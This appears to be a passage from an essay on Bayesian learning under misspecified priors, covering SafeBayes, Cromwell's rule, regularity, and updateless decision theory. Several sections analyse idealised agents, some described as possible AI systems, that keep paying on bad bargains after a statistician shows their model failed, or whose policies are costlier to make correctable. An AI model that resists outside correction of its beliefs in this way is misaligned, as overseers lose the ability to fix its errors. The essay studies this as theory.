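Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood in Bayes' theorem (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values for η. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates how well, on average, a single hypothesis drawn at random from the weakened posterior would predict the next observation. It then chooses the η with the best total score. Because the algorithm scores hypotheses one at a time, a mixture of bad hypotheses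 gains no advantage from predicting well as a whole. In a simpler experiment with polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4 after 100 data points.

SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary inference when the models were correct and far better when they weren't. When the data included the easy points, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable because half the points carried little information.

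Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause trouble. They also stress that finite experiments can't prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever with infinitely many predictors, though Grünwald and Langford had proved that this happens in an artificial classification problem. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that weakening the likelihood can't solve every problem of misspecification.

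Lowering η doesn't help in the coin example, because it makes the agents more cautious about the hypotheses they have but doesn't add the missing one. With η = 1/2, each heads multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3. If the true bias is 0.6, the agents still converge on 0.75, only more slowly. If the coin is fair, they still have credences of 0.5 and 0.9 whenever they have seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

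An agent that trusts its prior would also have no reason to weaken the likelihood, as SafeBayes does. It would believe that the true process is among its hypotheses, and so expect no other rule to beat conditioning. It would have a reason to weaken the likelihood only if it suspected that its prior had left something out.

### Which mistakes survive competition

Economists have asked what happens when such suspicions arise from outside an agent. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) states that a purely Bayesian agent would keep every misspecification forever, and so studies a population instead. Each generation inherits a set of hypotheses, adopts whichever of them best fit the previous generation's data, and acts on them. Sets that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Occasionally a few mutant agents consider a wider set, and a misspecification persists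 if behaviour then returns to what it was before.

In one example, sellers can charge $2 or $10. Average sales are 42 units minus four for each dollar of the price, so the low price earns $68 on average and the high price $20. The sellers instead believe that average sales would be 28 to 32 units at a price of zero and fall by 1.5 to 2.5 units per dollar.

The closest hypothesis depends on the data, which depend on the prices that sellers choose. In the only equilibrium, a quarter of the sellers charge $2 and the rest charge $10. The hypothesis that best fits the resulting sales is that customers buy 30 units minus 2.5 for each dollar of the price, so both prices would earn $50. Mutants who consider a slightly wider range of hypotheses conclude that customers are more sensitive to price. They charge $2 and earn more, so the old mistake does not survive.

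With different starting assumptions, the mistake can survive in the same market. Suppose the sellers allow for demand to drop by 3 to 10/3 units per dollar, from a starting point between 33 and 40. In one equilibrium, 35 out of 36 sellers charge $2. They now err mainly by underestimating overall demand, so mutants with a slightly wider range revise the starting point upwards, which makes charging $10 look better. The narrower range survives because the mutants earn less, even though they explain the data more accurately.

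Fudenberg and Lanzani find the same effect with larger changes in belief. In another example, workers believe they pay a single tax rate, when the rate is about 17% on low incomes and 92% on income above a threshold. They estimate a flat rate of 21% and work too hard. Mutants who allow for a rising rate mostly see incomes near the threshold, where the rate jumps, and conclude it rises steeply everywhere. They work too little and are worse off than workers who believe in a flat tax.

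An equilibrium also survives if the wider hypotheses don't fit the data any better. This always happens when the agents are wrong only about actions they don't take, as with the agent that never tried the new road. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) therefore counts a model as correctly specified only if one of its hypotheses gives the true distribution of outcomes for every available action.

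A misspecified model can sometimes displace a correct one. He and Libgober (2020, revised 2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, give conditions under which this can happen only if the misspecified model allows several beliefs and so leaves room for learning from data. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, also studies which errors persist against competing models. In this literature the correction comes from new hypotheses and comparisons of results, which conditioning on the old prior doesn't provide.

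### Checking a model and replacing it

Statisticians routinely introduce new hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi describe the posterior predictive check, in which a statistician fits a model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size, and sees whether the real data look like the simulated ones.

Suppose the coin with bias 0.6 lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The even-handed agent's odds on the heads-leaning coin are then 3^200 to 1, so its posterior does not show that the model is wrong. But data simulated from the fitted model contain about 750 heads, give or take 14, and the chance of 600 or fewer is below 1 in 10^20. The statistician can conclude that the model is wrong without knowing what should replace it. She might then spread her prior evenly over all biases and condition on the same tosses, which gives a 0.60 probability of heads on the next toss.

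Gelman and Shalizi give a real example from their work modelling how Americans vote by income. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the fitted curves against the survey answers, the two didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

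Gelman and Shalizi argue against trying to avoid such repairs by giving some prior weight to "none of the above". They say that this hypothesis doesn't determine how probable the data are, and that even if it did, including it could change the other probabilities substantially.

They compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person must rely on another whose interests may differ. The Bayesian agent, which may be a piece of software, is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist who employs it doesn't believe this, and needs checks from outside the model to keep it useful. On this view a prior is a working assumption that anyone may test and discard. Gelman admits that the philosophy behind this is underdeveloped, as *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports.

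### Bargains at the wrong odds

When the payoff in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch, an updateless agent makes the same mistakes as an updating one with the same prior. It takes the $8 bet on the coin with bias 0.6 and loses 20 cents on average. It can lose more when the payoff in one branch depends on what it does in another.

Suppose that a predictor arrives after 100 shared tosses with 60 heads and tosses the same coin once more. On tails, it asks for $200. On heads, it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If heads has probability p, being a payer is worth

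$100 · p − $200 · (1 − p) = $300 · p − $200

which is positive when p is above 2/3. Both agents from the bag would forecast 0.75, so if they are updateless they value paying at $25 and pay. With the true bias of 0.6, paying is worth −$20. If the predictor plays a new round every day, they lose an average of $20 a day for as long as it keeps coming. An updating agent with the same prior refuses on tails and loses nothing.

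The 100 shared tosses bring the two agents' exchange rates together at the wrong value, and no amount of shared evidence will correct it. An updateless agent that started with a uniform prior over all biases would forecast 0.598 here and refuse.

If the coin is fair, the exchange rate depends on when the predictor arrives. If heads lead by two at that moment, the even-handed agent assigns probability 0.9 to the coin being the heads-leaning one and forecasts heads at 0.70, so it adopts a policy of paying. When the lead disappears, its forecast returns to 0.50, but it still judges the earlier toss at 0.70 to 0.30.

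The updateless agent's policy could include the statistician's check, telling it to switch to the wider prior if the record looks nothing like simulated data. But the agent would evaluate this policy using a prior that contains no world with a bias of 0.6. Under that prior, a record of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses is almost entirely explained by the heads-leaning coin landing tails extraordinarily often. The $8 bet is worth $6 by that reckoning, so declining it for a certain $5 wastes a dollar.

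The expected loss from including the check is still tiny, because the prior gives such records a probability below 1 in 10^20. An agent with even a slight independent preference for checking its model would include it.

Cross-branch payoffs can make the check much more expensive. Take the agent that favours the heads-leaning coin by nine to one, and suppose the predictor tosses the coin before anyone else does. The agent's forecast is 0.70, so it values being a payer at $10. But the predictor pays only agents that would hand over the $200 whatever they saw later, including a failed check. An agent that would stop paying when its model failed could never win the $100. By its prior, making its policy correctable would cost it $10, instead of less than a dollar in 10^20.

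The coin lands tails, and the agent then watches 1,000 tosses, 600 of which land heads. A statistician shows the agent that its model has failed and offers a better one, under which the bargain was never worth making. The agent can understand the demonstration and still pay the $200, because it still ranks policies by its old prior.

### A flexible human and a rigid agent

This comparison is arguably unfair because it sets a human statistician, who may change her mind in ways no formula describes, against an idealised agent that has to obey its rule. A pure updating agent is just as rigid. It also thinks that declining the $8 bet wastes a dollar, and it has no more reason than an updateless agent to accept a prior that includes biases it has ruled out. Fudenberg and Lanzani observe that a pure Bayesian keeps every misspecification, and this applies equally to both kinds of agent.

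The objection is correct about bets within a single branch. There the statistician does something neither decision rule recommends, and being updateless adds no further harm. The statistician can also go wrong, as with the workers who improved their theory of taxation and ended up worse off.

The test is fairer if a statistician can overwrite both agents' priors. The statistician only has to replace the updating agent's current probabilities. That agent then declines the $8 bet, and it has no old bargains to reconsider because it would have refused the predictor anyway. For the updateless agent, the statistician has to replace the evaluation prior, including the weights on branches that can no longer happen.

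If the statistician replaces the agent's prior, the agent stops paying for bad bargains, but a predictor may foresee this. An agent whose statistician might later cancel its payments isn't a reliable payer, so it can also miss out on good bargains, such as Omega's original offer of $10,000 against $100. The updating agent loses nothing comparable by accepting correction, because it never had access to those bargains unless it signed a contract in advance, and replacing its prior won't release it from that contract.

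## What Cromwell's rule insures against

Conditioning can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, so the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule against starting there. Under the rule, as Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states it, an event should get probability one only if logic shows it to be true, and zero only if logic shows it to be false. Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in a letter of August 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A stricter version also covers arithmetic, so even a claim about a digit of π gets a probability strictly between zero and one.

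In a passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley says that a decision-maker who gives something probability zero will never respond to any data about it, "which is surely absurd". He therefore advises leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, he says, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and you still wouldn't change your mind.

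Suppose the samples are a billion times more probable if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. Someone who gave cheese a prior probability of one in a million now has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of it, while someone who started at zero is still at zero. Lindley's point was that keeping a one-in-a-million probability for even so implausible a hypothesis does almost no harm, and makes a great difference if such evidence turns up.

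### A limit on the total loss

We can work out both the cost and the benefit. Let T be the process that in fact generates the observations, and suppose the agent's prior gives it probability ε. The prior is then a mixture

P = ε · T + (1 − ε) · R

where R stands for everything else the agent considers possible. For every event E, it follows that

P(E) ≥ ε · T(E)

So T is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and by the merging theorem the agent's forecasts will, with T-probability one, merge with those of someone who knew T from the start. This is the "grain of truth" Kalai and Lehrer relied on. The probability comes from the process itself, unlike the certainty Belot complained of. The guarantee still requires T to be in the mixture, so reserving a millionth of the prior probability for "none of the above" isn't enough.

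The inequality also limits how much the agent can lose while it learns. Charge a forecaster −ln p whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. A forecast of 90% then costs 0.11, one of 50% costs 0.69, and one of 1% costs 4.6. An agent's successive forecasts multiply to the prior probability of the whole history, so its total charge after history h is −ln P(h). Someone who knew T would have paid −ln T(h). The difference is what ignorance has cost the agent:

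ln [T(h) / P(h)] ≤ ln(1/ε)

This limit holds for every history, and so on average too, no matter how long the agent has been watching. If ε is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, about the total log loss from forecasting 20 tosses of a fair coin at 50% each. If the truth lies in R instead, setting aside that one-in-a-million probability adds at most ln[1/(1 − ε)], or about 0.000001, to the agent's total log loss.

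For example, suppose an agent is almost certain that a coin is fair, but gives one in a million to its landing heads 60% of the time, which is the truth. Each heads multiplies the odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.2, and each tails multiplies them by 0.8. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per toss. It has to rise by 13.8 to reach even odds, which takes about 686 tosses. Luck can easily make this a few hundred tosses more or fewer, since the standard deviation is about 260.

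If the coin is fair, the agent will probably never reach even odds. The likelihood ratio then behaves like the fortune of a gambler who bets at fair odds, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding $1 million.

Suppose the agent can choose before each toss between $4.50 for certain and a bet that pays $8 if the coin lands heads. The bet is worth $4 if the coin is fair and $4.80 with the true bias. The agent takes the $4.50 for about 711 tosses, losing an average of 30 cents each time, and then switches to the bet for good, apart from a few lapses. Its total loss is about $210. An agent that assigned zero probability to every bias above 1/2, including the true one, would lose an average of 30 cents a toss forever.

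### More hypotheses than a prior can cover

No one can follow the rule exactly with real-number probabilities. At most a thousand rival hypotheses can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, and at most a million can each have at least one in a million. A similar limit holds for every positive probability, so only countably many rivals can have one. A coin has uncountably many possible biases, so every prior assigns most of them a probability of zero.

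This does little harm with a coin. Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that, for independent observations with finitely many possible values, an agent's opinion concentrates on the true parameter exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that parameter. For a coin, a neighbourhood is a small range of biases around the true one.

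An agent that spreads its prior evenly over all biases assigns zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.6. If 60% of tosses land heads, the agent's total loss from ignorance is about 3.2 after 1,000 tosses and 6.7 after a million. The loss has no upper limit, but it takes about 1.5 trillion tosses to pass 13.8. In practice, prior weight near the truth can therefore help more than a small weight on the truth itself.

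### A die with infinitely many faces

Freedman showed that a natural repair to Cromwell's rule, requiring positive probability for every neighbourhood of every hypothesis, isn't enough once the observations can take infinitely many values. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes the problem as rolling a die with a face for every positive whole number and trying to learn each face's probability. Here a neighbourhood of the true die contains all the dice whose probabilities nearly match its own on some finite list of faces.

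In one of Freedman's examples, the true die follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. Face 1 comes up a quarter of the time, and each later face is three quarters as likely as the one before. The agent's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this die. Yet as the rolls accumulate, the agent becomes certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, under which face 1 comes up three quarters of the time. Freedman proved that such a prior exists for any false distribution.

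He traced the problem to the rare faces. A finite record contains only finitely many faces, but the agent has to draw conclusions about all of them, and a strong prior belief about the rare ones can decide the outcome.

In a simplified version, let H₂₀ be a hypothesis that almost exactly matches the true die on faces 1 to 20 but makes each later face about 10^411 times less probable than it really is. These later faces come up on only about 0.3% of rolls, but when one does, the odds on H₂₀ collapse. Averaged over all rolls, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true die to H₂₀ is about 3.0, while the divergence to the false geometric distribution is only 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2. The evidence therefore favours the false distribution, even though the probability H₂₀ gives every event is within a third of a percentage point of the true one.

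We can construct a similar hypothesis H_k for every k, matching the true die on its first k faces and with a divergence of about 3. We then give half the prior to the false distribution and spread the other half over H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on. Every neighbourhood of the true die contains H_k for all large enough k, so it has positive prior probability. At any stage there are some H_k under which no almost impossible face has come up yet, but if the prior weights shrink fast enough as k grows, these H_k have too little weight to matter, and the agent becomes certain of the false distribution.

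Lorraine Schwartz's condition from the 1960s rules this out by measuring closeness differently. For every positive number δ, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is less than δ. The prior above fails this test because none of its hypotheses has a divergence from the truth below 2. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) describes later work that found inconsistency where the condition fails, and that added requirements to guarantee the stronger kinds of convergence statisticians need to estimate densities. When Schwartz's condition holds, so does a weaker form of the limit on total loss. If hypotheses within δ of the truth have a combined weight of w, the expected loss from ignorance over n observations is at most ln(1/w) + n · δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the average loss per observation tends to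 zero.

There are also priors that learn every possible die. Freedman suggested building them by breaking a stick of length one. The first piece has a random length, which is the probability of face 1. The second piece is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of face 2, and so on. An agent can choose almost any prior it likes for finitely many faces and use the stick for the rest, so it can keep its actual opinions.

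However, doing what Cromwell's rule seems to recommend can spoil such a prior. Suppose the agent hears of a theory that predicts an exact probability for every face, and sets aside 1% for it. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that the resulting mixture can fail to converge to the truth, even though the original prior always would. The agent's opinion about the die can therefore go permanently wrong, even though its forecasts hardly suffer by the logarithmic score. The new prior gives every history at least 99% of its old probability, so it adds at most about 0.01 to the total loss.

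According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians tended to respond to the early counterexamples by saying that nobody would use such priors. In 1986 the pair answered with priors that practising statisticians had proposed. In one case, an agent wants to measure a quantity from repeated readings with random errors. It knows only that the errors are distributed symmetrically around zero, so it puts a prior on the quantity and a flexible prior on the error distribution. For certain error distributions with three peaks, averaging the readings would give the right answer, but the agent's estimate ends up too high by a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half.

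The method works if the distribution of the true errors has a single peak of a suitably regular shape, so this is no reason to distrust every flexible prior. But looking for zero probabilities in a prior isn't enough to detect this fault.

### Must a rational agent avoid every zero?

Philosophers have debated a general principle called regularity, which resembles Lindley's rule. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states it as the requirement that a rational agent give probability zero only to what is false in every possibility it recognises. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended regularity in 1980, partly for Lindley's reasons. Lewis wrote that an agent that violated regularity would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence.

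Regularity also requires a positive probability for the proposition that a fair coin, tossed forever, will land heads every time. The chance of heads on the first n tosses is 1/2^n, and the infinite run can't be more probable than that for any n, so no positive real number is small enough to be its probability. Lewis and Skyrms therefore proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to construct the hyperreals, a number system that contains them.

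In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals don't help with the infinite run of heads:

1. Let x be the probability that every toss from the first onwards lands heads, and y the probability that every toss from the second onwards does.
2. The first of these events happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and all the later ones do too. The tosses are independent, so x = y/2.
3. The tosses from the second onwards are also an infinite sequence of fair tosses. They merely start later, so y = x.
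4. Therefore x = x/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, rejects the third step, arguing that if x is a positive infinitesimal, then y is twice as large because the later sequence has to produce one fewer heads. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, reply to Williamson as part of a full theory of such probabilities. Williamson's defenders answer that a coin's chance of landing heads on every toss can't depend on when the tossing starts. The dispute is therefore about whether two events that are alike in every relevant respect must have the same probability. If they must, regularity can't survive the argument.

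In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek argues that regularity is untenable as a requirement of rationality. In the standard mathematics, some events have no probability at all, and if the range of probability values is fixed, a large enough set of possibilities must include some with probability zero. Defenders reply that we can then choose a larger system of hyperreals. Hájek objects that leaving the range of values open abandons the framework that regularity was supposed to supplement.

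Easwaran raises a problem that bears more directly on Lindley's purpose. Suppose a hypothesis A has infinitesimal probability, and the agent learns B, which had an ordinary positive probability. Then P(A | B) can't exceed P(A)/P(B), which is still infinitesimal. In the coin example, each heads multiplies the odds on the 0.6 hypothesis by only 1.2. If those odds start out infinitesimal, no finite number of tosses can bring them near even, because that would require multiplying them by more than any finite factor. An infinitesimal prior is therefore no better than zero at protecting an agent from stubbornness in the face of ordinary evidence.

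Easwaran also thinks the hyperreals make distinctions that no one's opinions contain. Vann McGee showed that infinitesimal probabilities and Popper functions are closely related. But many assignments of infinitesimals correspond to the same Popper function, and some of these assignments lead to different decisions.

He answers the charge of stubbornness with a dilemma. If an agent can learn something to which it gave probability zero, a Popper function already lets it come to believe other things that had probability zero. If an agent can never learn such things, it isn't stubborn to refuse to believe propositions that only such evidence could support.

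This seems right for exact biases and infinite runs, which no finite record could establish. It is less convincing for the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Astronauts returning with cheese would be ordinary evidence for that claim, but a person who had given it zero probability would have to conclude that the astronauts were lying. Lindley's advice is sound for hypotheses that ordinary evidence could support, and for those it recommends an ordinary probability like one in a million.

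### What the rule buys an updateless agent

Within a single branch, an updateless agent gets the same benefit from Cromwell's rule as an updating agent. If it gives the 0.6 hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million, it too will switch to the $8 bet after about 711 tosses.

A payoff in an old branch changes this. Suppose Omega's coin lands tails, and an updateless agent gave tails a prior probability of one in a million. With the usual $10,000 prize on heads, the agent pays any bill below

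$10,000 × 0.999999 / 0.000001 = $9,999,990,000

or about $10 billion. With a prior probability of zero there was no limit, so the rule does impose a ceiling, but one that is far above what almost anyone could pay.

Small probabilities have very different effects on the two kinds of agent. The table compares the number of tosses an updating agent needs when it gives probability ε to the true bias of 0.6 and the rest to a fair coin with the largest bill an updateless agent pays when it gives probability ε to tails:

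| Prior probability ε | Updating agent: tosses to reach even odds | Updateless agent: largest bill it pays on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 228 | $990,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 457 | about $100 million |
| 1 in a million | 686 | about $10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1,029 | about $10 trillion |
| Infinitesimal or zero | never | no limit |

The number of tosses an updating agent needs grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so Lindley didn't need to choose the exact probability carefully. If he had left a billionth instead of a millionth, the agent would have needed another 343 tosses. The largest bill an updateless agent will pay grows with 1/ε itself, so the same change makes that bill a thousand times higher. To refuse a bill of $1 million, the updateless agent would have had to give tails a probability of almost 1%, much more than anyone would normally leave for the moon being made of green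 cheese.

The agent's policy is good if its prior is right, since it wins $10,000 in all but one case in a million. But if the coin is fair and the bill is $9 billion, the policy loses about $4.5 billion on average. By the time the coin lands tails and reveals the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

As with the hundred shared tosses, the same evidence would have been enough if it had come earlier. Suppose the agent's prior gives the coin a two-in-a-million chance of being fair and otherwise assumes it has two heads, so the probability of tails is again one in a million. If the coin lands tails once before the predictor appears, the agent becomes certain that it is fair. The agent then weighs heads and tails equally on the predictor's own toss and won't pay a bill above $10,000. If the predictor's toss is the first one, tails still proves that the coin is fair, but the agent pays up to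 $10 billion.

### More worlds with claims on the agent

The rule also makes an updateless agent consider more worlds, because every possibility given a positive probability adds a permanent term to the sum it uses to rank policies. A designer who follows Lindley's advice will admit many false worlds, since the designer can't know which of the unlikely ones is true. Some of the false worlds may resemble Lizard World.

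Suppose a designer adds 10,000 strange worlds, each with a probability of one in a million, for a total of 1%. The remaining 99% goes to Earth, where the agent can take a $100 loss or avoid it. Each strange world can pay the agent up to $10,000 for taking the loss, so one such world adds at most a cent to the expected value of taking it. But if all of them pay the full amount, they add 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.99 × $100 = $99. The agent therefore takes the loss, even once it is certain that it is on Earth.

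The worlds' rewards and punishments might cancel, as one of Demski's readers suggested. If each world is as likely to punish the loss as to reward it, independently of the others, the surplus on one side will typically be about 100 worlds out of 10,000, which is worth only $1. That is too little to justify a $100 loss, though the agent might still accept a loss of less than a dollar.

This calculation holds only if the worlds have no common tendency, and a prior that favours simplicity could introduce one. In Solomonoff's prior, a program that is one bit shorter gets roughly twice the weight. If rewarding the loss took one bit less to describe than punishing it, the rewarding worlds would have two thirds of the 1% and the punishing worlds one third. The difference is worth about $33, so the agent would accept losses up to about $34. Demski doubted that everything would cancel, and in this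 example a one-bit difference is enough to prevent it.

Another reader of Demski's essay thought that limited computing power would keep most strange worlds out of the calculation. An agent that can't consider every possibility should focus on those that are more probable and easier to compute, and worlds with limits like ours would have little reason to simulate us in return. Real agents may well behave this way, but an agent that ignores a world gives it zero weight in its decisions, the kind of zero Cromwell's rule was meant to prevent.

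A more promising reply is to make the weights much smaller. An updating agent that gives the true bias a prior probability of one in a trillion still reaches even odds after about 1,372 tosses, only twice as many as with one in a million, and an updateless agent learns just as fast within a branch. If the designer gives each of the 10,000 strange worlds a weight of one in a trillion, their combined influence on the agent falls from $100 to a hundredth of a cent. If the amount each world can pay is limited, the designer can include very many possibilities and keep most of the benefit of learning, with hardly any effect on the agent's conduct on Earth.

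But the agent may actually be in one of those unlikely worlds. That world's small weight then no longer protects the agent, because Earth is now the imaginary world that influences what the agent does, and Earth has nearly all the weight. The agent can see that it is in the strange world, and can learn to bet correctly on anything that happens there. Yet if someone on Earth would have paid it $10,000 for being willing to make a sacrifice in the strange world, it will give up as much as $10 quadrillion. The designer could reduce this figure by giving the strange world more weight, but that would also increase the strange world's influence in the far more likely case that the agent is on Earth.

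## Proposals for restoring learning to an updateless agent

Cromwell's rule concerns an agent's starting prior, so an updateless agent has to apply it before it knows much about the world. Several writers have looked for ways to let such an agent correct itself later. Some let it change its evaluation prior, while others keep the prior but limit how much the agent must give up in one branch for the sake of another. Demski's forum post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in the probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

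### A driver who had not thought of everything

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have failed to conceive of some relevant possibility. They worry that AI systems may commit too early. If the first party to commit gets the better deal, each party has a reason to commit before it has thought much. It may later undergo awareness growth, meaning that it conceives of a possibility to which it had assigned no probability at all, and find that the commitment was a mistake.

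Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would answer a dare with a dare, and otherwise it dares. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever she would do. Alice's payoffs are as follows:

| Alice's plan if the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
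|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If Alice's prior probability of a crazy predictor is p, planning to dare is worth −10p and planning to swerve is worth −1. Swerving is better when p is above 1/10.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and is sure that the predictor will swerve. The predictor dares, and she then realizes that some predictors might dare regardless. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. An open-mindedly updateless agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had thought of this possibility. It then follows the best policy under that revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/2, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

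This revision is different from conditioning. Suppose Alice decides that the right prior probability was 5%. Daring is then worth −0.5, so she still dares. She can also work out that the predictor must be crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her plan and swerved. An updating agent would condition on this and swerve, losing 1 instead of 10, but the open-minded agent knowingly crashes. Revision has added a possibility to the sum it uses to rank policies, without removing the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

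Open-mindedness therefore helps an agent whose prior left out the truth. In the earlier example of the coin with bias 0.6, the updateless agent kept paying $200 on a bargain even after a statistician had shown it that its model was wrong. An open-minded agent could adopt the wider prior that spreads probability evenly over all biases. The bargain was worth −$50 from the start under that prior, so the agent would stop paying. But it would still pay Omega every week on one old toss and obey the lizards, because in those cases it had already thought of all the relevant possibilities.

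### How much weight a new idea deserves

Alice's decision depends on whether the new hypothesis gets a probability above 10%, and there is no agreed way to choose that probability. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, due to Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, on which awareness growth should leave the ratio between the probabilities of old, incompatible hypotheses unchanged. If a detective considers the butler and the gardener equally likely to be guilty and then thinks of the cook, the butler and the gardener should remain equally likely. The proposal doesn't determine how likely the cook should be.

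Macé and colleagues report that Anna Mahtani, and also Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, reject even this as a general norm, because a new idea can bear on the old comparison. If the detective realises that the study might have had a second key, kept in the pantry, the butler should become more likely relative to the gardener. Richard Pettigrew found that the standard arguments for conditioning, when applied to awareness growth, support several different norms, some too weak and others too strong. He concluded that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence.

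This freedom can undermine merging. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed an open-minded Bayesianism that adds statistical hypotheses as people propose them. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this approach loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis. They offer a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

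Hypotheses added late can mislead an agent if they are made to fit data it has already seen. Suppose that after 40 tosses of a fair coin, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly this record and will land heads from now on. The new hypothesis gives the record a probability of one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it about one in 1.1 trillion. If the agent revises its original prior to give the new hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, that hypothesis becomes about a billion times as probable as the fair coin. The next tails refutes it, but someone can then propose another. The agent could avoid this by testing each new hypothesis only on later tosses, or by giving it the weight such a detailed guess deserved before the first toss, which is at most about one in a trillion. Macé and colleagues favour priors that come from general principles, and here those principles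 would have to keep the weight of such guesses that low.

### When someone else supplies the idea

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If it foresees that she will respond to its daring by thinking of crazy predictors and then swerving, it dares. She gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got from the same predictor.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define a cautious variant that revises its plan unless that would make it exploitable. In this game the cautious agent dares, which it values at −5 by its revised prior if crazy predictors have a probability of 1/2. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that accepts some exploitation, which seems right in this case because the cautious agent risks a crash to avoid a small loss.

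One critic replied that the race to commit would start again, with agents doing crazy things to make others take crazy agents seriously. The proposal's defenders answered that such tactics can only make an agent aware of something it would have wanted to consider from the beginning. This is a good answer if Alice's revised probability reflects how common crazy predictors are, but not if she gives a high prior probability to whatever someone has just shown her.

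Refusing to revise isn't always possible. A player may discover that the rules forbid the move she had planned, in which case she has no instructions under a closed-minded policy. Another commenter suggested setting aside some probability for unknown hypotheses. This might have made Alice more careful at the start, but she would still have to decide what to do when she thought of a specific hypothesis.

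### Judging by a later posterior

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski considers letting ordinary evidence change the evaluation prior after a delay. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ the result of conditioning it on the first n observations. He defines two properties:

- Eventual Learning: at each time t, the agent chooses as an updateless agent with prior P_f(t) would, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.
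- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.

To illustrate Eventual Learning, suppose that f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and that the agent observes the result of each week's toss that week. Suppose also that Omega tosses a coin in week 1 and asks for $100 every week because of it. The agent judges the first nine requests by P₀, which gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it pays. In week 10 it starts using P₁, under which the coin certainly landed tails, and it stops paying, after a total of $900.

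Suppose that Omega tosses a new coin every week. In week 500 the agent uses P₅₀, which contains no information about the 500th toss, so it pays. It does the same every week, and in the long run it collects $10,000 about half the time. The delay therefore separates the two cases as Demski wanted. It also solves the Lizard World problem, because Lizard World has no weight once the agent's evaluation prior includes the observation that it is on Earth.

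The definition doesn't fix the length of the delay. If f(t) equals t, there is no delay, and the agent is an ordinary updating agent that never pays Omega. If f grows extremely slowly, the agent might obey the lizards for a million years and still satisfy Eventual Learning. Even with f(t) equal to t/10, an agent that loses a toss in week 100 will keep paying for it until week 999. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to describe something an updateless agent can fail to do, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

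Learning-UDT looks similar but keeps the original decision rule almost intact. Because the condition covers n = 0, the agent must eventually act in line with P₀ as well as with all the later posteriors. This is possible only if their recommendations come to agree, so Learning-UDT is a requirement on the prior and the problem.

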